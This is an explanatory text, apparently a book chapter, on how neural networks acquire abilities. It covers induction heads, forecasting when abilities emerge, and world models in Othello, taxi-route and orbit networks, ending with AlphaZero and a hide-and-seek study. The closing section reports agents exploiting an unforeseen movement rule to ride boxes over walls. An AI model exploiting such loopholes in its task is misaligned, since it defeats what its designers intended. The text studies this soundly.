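The best-studied ability in language models is a modest one, continuing a sequence that has appeared before. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that work together. Given the tokens A B C A B, the pair predicts C, as follows:

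1. The first head, in an earlier layer, adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of C now carries the record "preceded by B".
2. The second head, called the induction head, takes the current token, B, searches for a position with that record, finds C, and raises the probability that C comes next.

The rule works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues tried their models on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models with induction heads were better at finishing the name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" until then.

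The researchers measured how much better each of 34 models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a sign of how well it used what it had already read. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 (in the logarithmic units of the loss) in a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer to carry out the first step of an induction head, never showed this rise.

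Because two things can happen together without one causing the other, Olsson and colleagues changed the models' design so that a single head could use the preceding token directly. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper ones gained it sooner than before. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, this is stronger evidence than removing a head from a finished model, which shows only that the finished model needs that head.

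The evidence was weaker for large models, with as few as 15 snapshots of training and no removal experiments. The broader claim that induction heads account for most of what models learn from their input text is also disputed. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed the ability to learn a task from a few worked examples to a different set of heads.

### Why it forms abruptly

Neither step of the circuit is much use without the other. The first step records the preceding token, but this doesn't improve predictions until a later head searches for that record, and the search is useless until such records exist.

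An ability can form suddenly when it depends on the product of several quantities. Suppose training should bring the product a × b × c to 1, and all three start at 0.1, so the product is 0.001. Raising a by 0.1 adds only another 0.001, so training barely changes a. If b and c were already at 1, the same change in a would add 0.1, a hundred times as much. Progress is therefore very slow while all three are small, but each gain speeds up the others.

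Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this explanation on small transformers. The network had to label a handwritten character by matching it to one of two labelled examples. For a long time its accuracy stayed at 50%, because it had learned only that the answer was one of the two labels shown. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

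The researchers reran the training with parts of the circuit fixed in their finished state from the start, so only the rest had to be learned. They found three parts: recording the preceding token, matching, and copying the label to the output. Copying improved smoothly when it was the only part left to learn, and matching improved almost as smoothly. When the parts had to develop together, the long plateau and the sudden drop in loss came back. So an abrupt change in a score doesn't require an abrupt change in any one part of the network.

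It doesn't have to be unpredictable either. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads appear:

updates = e¹³·²⁶ / (B⁰·³⁷ × C⁰·⁶²)

Here B is the number of texts the model processes per update and C is the length of each text in tokens. Doubling B reduces the number of updates by about 23%. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the observed timing at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. The heads never formed with texts of 16 tokens or fewer.

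### The luck of the seed

Such a formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. But for some abilities, runs that differ only in their random seed can differ in whether the network learns the ability.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 transformers at each of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did the same for a counting task with 250 seeds. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks doing well on the longer problems, others mostly failing, and few in between.

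Developers usually train only one model of each size, so a gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. One run at each size could easily give fail, fail, succeed, succeed, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes. A different set of seeds could put the jump somewhere else. In the counting task, using the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues found one seed (number 93) for which accuracy jumped at a certain size and another (number 205) for which it rose almost in a straight line.

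Researchers disagree about whether harsh scoring creates the jumps seen between model sizes. Harsh scoring alone did not create the split here, since the two clusters remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marks with a continuous measure of error. Size also mattered. No seed succeeded below a certain size, and successful runs appeared abruptly above it, though that size was much smaller than the one at which most runs succeeded.

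Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated this with a finished model, Qwen2.5. They scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 different ways, then trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10% questions in the mixture, some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version could answer in the required format and others could not, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version relearned the format every time. This only partly substitutes for training from scratch, and much of what the runs gained or lost was the ability to use the format. Still, if a developer trains one model and it fails a test, the failure is weaker evidence about the next run of the same size than about that model.

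### Forecasting each run

If parts of an ability form before the ability itself, an observer tracking those parts should be able to predict when the ability will appear in a particular run. Howe (2026) tested this with induction in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, training 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds on an artificial language in which sequences sometimes repeated. The ability counted as present once a network predicted repeated material better than new material by a fixed margin in two consecutive tests. The networks met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

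Howe's rule was to forecast induction once the score for the circuit's first step, the head that records the preceding token, passed 0.10. The 30 networks crossed this threshold in almost the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed to gain the ability.

An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a jump already in progress. Copying improved slightly before the jump, but this improvement did not predict when the jump would happen.

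Howe used half of the runs to set the forecast's margin, an interval about 300 steps wide, and all 15 of the other runs fell within it. Someone who knew only the settings would have had to allow for the full spread of 1,750 steps.

Howe then froze the rule and applied it to new runs. With a wider network and less repetition in the data, all ten runs gained the ability within the forecast interval. With a new artificial language, nine of ten did.

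#### False alarms and a trap

To check for false alarms, Howe also built networks that could not gain the ability. Some trained on data without any repetition, where induction would not have helped them, and others had only one layer. The whole project included 33 of these blocked networks. The alarm did not go off on the early ones, but this result made it look more reliable than it was. In such a simple language, recording the preceding token is useful only for induction, so the blocked networks never learned to do it.

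Howe therefore designed a language to trigger false alarms, one in which the preceding token helps predict the next even when nothing repeats. All ten blocked networks now developed the first head for this other purpose, so the alarm was wrong in every case.

The repaired alarm required two signs at the same test, the head and some early improvement in copying. It gave no false alarms on the blocked networks in either type of language. It also put ten runs that did gain the ability in exactly the right order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. The original alarm had passed two blind tests but failed completely once its circuit had another use, which shows how much a forecaster has to know.

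The warning time also failed to stay fixed when Howe halved the learning rate, which made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. The alarm did come at a roughly constant proportion of the training steps needed for the ability to appear, typically 84% over 80 runs. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the ability should therefore arrive around step 5,950, within a window from 5,550 to 6,800. In a further blind test, the ability arrived within the predicted window in all five runs. The windows were wide enough to make this a fairly easy test, but the results were also bunched closely around the central forecast. Howe has no established explanation for the 84% figure.

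In three families of public language models, the first head also formed before the induction ability. One of them, OLMo-2, had the head but not the ability after a billion tokens. The forecasts for individual runs could not be tested on these models, because each configuration had been trained only once. The smallest Pythia model partly lost induction late in training, which shows that an ability can fade.

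### Abilities without a name

These experiments count against one version of the old fear, that an ability can appear between one test and the next with no precursor. In the networks whose internals researchers examined, the mechanisms behind the ability had been forming for much of training. But these early signs were useful only to people who already knew what to look for. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network, Park and colleagues needed to know that size and colour were the properties to adjust, and Howe needed years of earlier work on induction heads.

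Howe acknowledges how far these experiments are from the largest models. The forecasts concern one ability in small networks, and most abilities that worry people have no known precursor. A leading developer trains one model at a time rather than thirty, and has no blocked copies for measuring false alarms. Howe thinks developers could build such copies at any scale, which would help with abilities they have already thought of.

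They would need an alarm for the others that works without a description of the ability. Howe tested one candidate, a measure of internal activity that used no labels, on grokking networks. It seemed at first to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms on new runs. It was responding largely to the changes Howe had made to the training, not to the coming ability. A better measure may still be possible.

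Training loss can also be measured without describing the ability, and it showed a bump when induction heads formed. The bump was visible because repetition is so common in text that the change affected a great many predictions at once. Olsson and colleagues point out that the appearance of arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve, and the same is presumably true of any other skill that matters to only a small share of the text.

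## Experiments on inferred rules: how completely a network learns

A network that starts passing a test may have learned the whole rule behind it, or only enough of the rule to pass. For most abilities it is hard to tell which, because nobody can write down the true rule for comparison. Some researchers have trained networks on things whose rules they know exactly, such as a board game, a street map or the orbit of a planet. They usually ask whether the network has a world model, an internal representation of the state or rules of whatever produced its training data.

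### A board game learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, some of which change with every move.

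In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares written as arbitrary symbols, and the input included no board and no information about colours, players or which squares are neighbours. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It can't have achieved this by memorising games, because another copy, trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on one particular square, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

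They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, in this case to label each square as empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network.

This shows that someone can work out the board from the network's activity, but not that the network uses that information. The list of moves fully determines the board, so any system that keeps a record of the moves contains the information in some form, and a powerful enough probe could compute the board from that record. The probe got some information even from the untrained network, since it did better than calling every square empty, which would have got about 47% of squares wrong.

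Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's activity in the middle of a calculation until the probe read one disc as having a different state. They left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, whereas they should have stayed the same if the network had not been using this representation. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors per position, and the predictions after the edit contained 0.12. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, for which the training data could not have supplied the answers.

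Probes can also miss information that a network has stored. The simplest type, a linear probe, got more than 20% of squares wrong, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the form was simple. The earlier linear probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

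### Testing a rule through its consequences

Researchers can also test a rule without examining the network's internals. The most obvious test, checking that each predicted move is legal, can be far too easy to pass. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

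A smaller version shows what a better test needs. Suppose there are two columns, left (L) and right (R), and each holds three discs.

| Moves so far | Discs in left and right columns | Is L legal next? | Is L then L legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R | 1 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| R, L | 1 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L, L | 2 and 0 | Yes | No |

The first two histories lead to the same board, so a system that has learned the rule should accept exactly the same continuations after both. The third leads to a different board, but the difference doesn't show until the second move. Vafa and colleagues measured whether a system accepts the same continuations after histories that reach the same state, and whether it accepts different ones after histories that reach different states. Both measures use continuations several moves long.

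They applied the measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example gave the origin, destination and a list of compass directions. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. All three did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

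The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Same state, same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
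| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Replacing 1% of turns cut the first network's share of valid routes to 66%. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so about a third of routes would contain at least one forced turn, which is close to the share that failed. Apparently a single forced turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

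Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the network's strange map.

Two versions of Othello-GPT scored very differently on the same measures. The version trained on random games passed the same-state test 98% of the time, while the version trained on about 110,000 games from human championships almost never passed. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with legal but unlikely ones, the championship version completed only 1% of games legally, compared with 99% for the random-game version. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a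 coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random games include the bad moves champions would never make. A move may be missing from championship games because it is illegal or only because it is poor, and a network trained only to predict champions' moves gains little by learning the difference. The championship data was also much smaller, which may account for part of the gap.

### A good map, badly used

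For two years the taxi study was among the best evidence that networks can perform well without a coherent world model. Then *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) partly overturned it by examining the internals of the random-walk network.

They found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. Given an intersection and a turn, a probe could also identify the next intersection in 89% of cases. To check that the network used the map, the researchers edited the taxi's encoded position, much as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, they changed its encoded position to a different intersection, also one turn away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the right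 turn for the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time with a randomly chosen intersection.

The network made illegal turns because it represented its position on the map incorrectly. It stored more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so each pattern slightly activated many others. On long and unusual routes, the signal for the true position weakened, and the pattern for another intersection could become stronger. The network then produced a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the real one.

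Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the same-state test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had correctly placed both taxis at the same intersection. The continuations failed because the whole ride was long and unusual.

When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, success on their own version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of rides still failed, so either a lost position explains only some of the failures or this repair was crude.

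The original conclusion still holds for the other two networks. The activity of the network trained on shortest routes reliably identified only 13% of intersections, and the activity of the network trained with simulated traffic identified 17%. Both had learned an internal compass that pointed towards the destination. A compass and rough knowledge of which turns are legal are apparently enough to find shortest routes in Manhattan, as long as the taxi isn't forced off them.

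A taxi can therefore make the same mistakes whether it has a bad map or uses a good one badly. The difference hardly matters to anyone relying on the taxi, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to repair it or predict its next mistake.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later found the law behind the ellipses. The gravitational force between two bodies is

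F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law gives Kepler's ellipses and also applies to problems that Kepler's rules don't cover.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to make predictions also learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then tested its inductive bias, which is how a network fills in the gaps when a few new examples leave many answers open. They call this test an inductive bias probe, but it is not a classifier that reads internal activity, as the name might suggest.

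Suppose a network has trained on walks along a line with five positions. The test goes as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each position to give it a label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a small number of walks, each labelled according to the position where it ends.
3. Ask the copy to label other walks.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.

If the network's way of learning is based on positions, two walks that end in the same place should get the same label, even if the steps were different. Write m(x) for the label that a copy gives to walk x. The two scores are

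respecting state = how often m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ end in the same place

distinguishing state = how often m(x) ≠ m(x′) when they end in different places

and the researchers rescale them so that 1 is perfect. Both are necessary, because a network that labelled every walk 0 would get full marks on the first and none on the second.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are numbers calculated from them. The network did badly, giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

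Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions in five samples. The program returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), the force doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple learning method the true state instead, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

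The five formulas show that the network's predictions of force followed no single law. This does not mean that the network had stored five laws of its own, since a program that searches for formulas will return one for any set of numbers, however messy.

The inductive bias probe can also make a network look worse than it is. Vafa and colleagues tried it on Othello, and separately trained networks on new tasks that depended on the board, such as identifying which colour had more discs.

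| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Accuracy at "which colour has more discs?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, no Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Trained on Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

By the first two scores, training on Othello had either not helped the network or made it worse. But the trained network learned the new task much better than one that started from scratch, so it must have learned something useful about the board. Across different types of network, those that scored better on the probe did tend to do better on the new tasks.

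### How the researchers' choices shaped the rule

The network failed to find gravity partly because of how the researchers encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the same network in *From Kepler to Newton* and found that it had learned this only roughly. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, it could not have calculated distances, let alone forces.

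Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. These networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins. What they represented internally depended on how many past positions they were given. With the last 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. With only the last two, probes could read the forces better than the dimensions. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

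The network with Kepler's ellipses made better predictions over long periods because noise affected it less. So training a network only to predict may not favor the deeper law, which may even make its predictions worse.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from editing Othello-GPT. Liu and colleagues read the forces with probes but did not alter them to see whether the predictions changed. Their orbits were also simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They limited the network to two positions because they already knew Newton's law, and someone looking for an unknown law would not have that hint.

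### Larger models

Most of these networks are small by current standards and learned from a single kind of data, so the gaps in what they learned might disappear in larger models trained on much more varied data. The 2026 evidence is mixed. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on plans for puzzles such as stacking blocks, where the rules forbid picking up a block that has another on top. It learned to solve almost all problems of the kind it had practised. Probes of its internal activity could then tell valid actions from invalid ones, but could recover only some of the facts about where things were. In some versions, the model's output probabilities separated valid from invalid actions poorly even though its internal activity separated them well, so it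 had learned more of the rule than its outputs showed. The model again learned a more complete rule from random walks than from efficient plans.

Other work suggests that size alone doesn't close the gaps in what a network learns. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five types of network on eight kinds of physical system. Larger models and more complex data helped in some conditions, but did not reliably prevent failures outside the range of the training data. *NewtPhys* (2026) asked 31 models questions about videos, then hid the object each question was about. Twelve models, most of them among the larger ones, did better with the object hidden. They were probably answering from general knowledge instead of using the video, which fails when an object behaves unusually.

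There is less evidence on the leading language models, and it is out of date. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people in three chairs, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. A year later, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and a few numbers, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models filled in the missing numbers badly. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training text, so they could presumably have stated the rule they failed to apply. That test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

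The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still lists the taxi study as evidence against coherent world models, along with tests in which GPT-4 invented routes and went in circles. That interpretation of the taxi study is now out of date, at least for the random-walk network.

### When part of a rule is enough

A task may require only an incomplete rule. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to write out the Othello board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one, so the network had recovered what they call "enough of" the board. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world* argues that a model trained to win could ignore any part of the board that doesn't affect winning.

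The taxi network's map was similarly economical. The patterns that overlapped most represented intersections with the same legal turns, so when the network mixed up two such intersections, its next turn was usually still legal.

It is also unclear whether people would pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues compared their networks with an exact rule, not with people. Kepler described orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravity, and many people who easily find their way around a city would probably draw a poor map of it. The detour test is a fairer comparison than the map, because experienced drivers can usually find a way around a closed road, while the networks trained on shortest routes usually could not.

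How dangerous a learning machine is depends more on what it can do than on whether it has inferred the right rule. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that language models have shown capability but not intelligence, which they define as using a few compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems. They compare the models to a calculator, which has long outdone people at arithmetic but cannot adapt one of its methods to a new purpose. They expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed people's in the same way. If they are right, the models' lack of intelligence is little reassurance, because a system can perform a task well, including a harmful one, with a rule that is only partly right.

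People also cannot predict where a system with an incomplete rule will be weak. Go programs that beat champions and the latest language models show the same mix of great strength and odd gaps. Nobody who saw the first taxi network find the shortest route 97% of the time would have guessed that one forced turn could ruin it. The random-walk network's position signal weakened most sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go, a situation that made up 0.1% of its ordinary rides. Beckmann and colleagues found this by comparing the network's internal activity with the true street map. Researchers have no complete map to compare with for subjects such as law or medicine.

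## Game-playing programs: fast, superhuman and still incomplete

Board games have complete written rules and a clear winner, so researchers can ask all three questions about a single program: how quickly it learned, whether it learned anything people had not anticipated, and what it failed to learn. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the best-studied examples. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo had started by learning from records of human games, but DeepMind's next programs used none.

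### Learning without a teacher

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The search tries out continuations, favouring moves with a high p, and uses v to evaluate the positions they lead to.

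Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a whole game against itself, using the search to choose every move.
2. For each position, it records the share of the search that went to each move. These shares, π, are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has looked ahead.
3. The rules of Go decide the winner. The result, z, is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
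4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The new network then guides the search in later games.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position has three possible moves and the search makes 800 visits to them.

| Move | Network's first guess, p | Visits by the search | Search's share, π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.10 |
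| B | 0.30 | 640 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.20 | 80 | 0.10 |

The network also gave v = 0.2, slightly favouring the player to move, who then lost. The first part of the loss is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and the second is 1.19. Training therefore lowers the network's value estimates for positions like this one and makes it more likely to play B. If its move probabilities had matched the search's shares exactly, the second part would have been 0.64, its lowest possible value.

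No person tells the network which moves are good. It learns from a slightly stronger player, the same network with a search added, and each improvement in the network also makes the search stronger. Samuel's checkers program corrected its scores by looking further ahead in much the same way, but people wrote its list of features. DeepMind supplied the rules, the scoring, the grid shape of the board and the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value.

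Much of the finished program's strength still came from the search. A larger version trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. Without the search, the network was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion.

### What "four hours" means

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. In those three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing them one at a time would have taken more than 12 years, so many games must have run at once.

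Adjusting AlphaGo Zero's network during training took 64 graphics processors, not counting the machines that generated the training games. Scientific American wrote that the training involved four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, but that is the number in the machine that played the matches.

The best-known speed record belongs to AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compared it with a leading earlier program in each game.

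| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier program | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Training time to overtake it | 4 hours | Under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Length of the whole run | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games played in the whole run | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

In a 100-game match, the fully trained chess program won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none.

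DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one. AlphaZero had played about 19 million games by the time it overtook Stockfish, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 5,000 years. It needed far more practice than any human player, but DeepMind could complete that practice in four hours. Those four hours matter more than the amount of practice for Wiener's worry that people would understand a machine too late.

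The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a game program could be both general and strong, and calls it surprising that one design could play three such different games. The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

### Human ideas in a program that never saw a human game

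AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but researchers took years to find out even part of what it had learned. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to detect concepts that chess players use, such as king safety or whether a piece is under threat. They took positions from 100,000 human games, calculated each concept's value with ordinary chess software, and tested whether a probe could recover that value from the network at different stages of a million-step training run.

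The probes found many of the concepts in the network, although its training data included no human games. For many of these concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. The number and type of pieces each side had left began to affect the network's evaluations by step 2,000, but king safety and mobility had little effect until about step 32,000. By step 128,000, its relative values for the pieces were close to those in chess books.

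The program's play changed abruptly in the same period. It adopted the common first move e4 within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training. The version saved at step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one saved at step 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, thought the earlier version lost because it misjudged what the pieces were worth.

AlphaZero did not learn chess in the order people did. Recorded human play began with an overwhelming preference for e4 and broadened over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero started with all opening moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. AlphaGo Zero departed more strikingly from the human order. Ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, are among the first things Go players learn, but Silver and colleagues found that the program mastered them surprisingly late. A tester who assumed that a system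 learns the easy lessons first would have badly underestimated AlphaGo Zero.

Chance also affected which moves AlphaZero came to prefer. In one much-studied chess opening, experts consider two replies for Black about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different seeds. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two gave the other reply 86% and 89%.

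The probes found only concepts that the researchers already knew to look for. The probes' accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network's layers, and most of the patterns that another method found in the later layers remained unexplained. As with Othello-GPT, probes alone could not show that the network used these concepts, but the researchers found separately that some of the concepts helped predict the network's evaluations.

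### Ideas that were new to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that people did not already have. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that the search preferred with worse lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated the two, so that

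v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ is the activity for the preferred line and z⁻ the activity for a rejected one. They favoured directions that used as few of the network's units as possible.

This gave them a large number of candidates, many of them familiar or useful in only one position. They first tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions of that kind. They kept a concept only if it helped this version with new examples more than training on random positions did, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then kept only the concepts that could be rebuilt more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

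They tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), identifies the players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Without being told what the concepts were, each player first solved puzzles based on three or four of them, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

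| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

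This is good evidence that AlphaZero's play contained ideas that the best human players had missed, even though people had been studying its games for years. The evidence that the grandmasters learned them is weaker. Only four grandmasters took part, there was no untaught group for comparison, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They also describe the ideas as familiar chess principles combined in unfamiliar ways. Because the method kept only concepts that a pupil could learn, the study provides little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

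### Hide-and-seek

A simulated world can have loopholes that chess does not, because its designers have to write the physics as well as the rules. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers could not move. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, but they earned nothing for doing so.

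Six strategies appeared in turn, each a response to the one before:

| Rounds played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
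| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Agents could also ride boxes, because an agent could move itself even when it was not touching the ground, and if it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. The designers had written that movement rule but had not foreseen what it allowed, which illustrates Turing's point about consequences.

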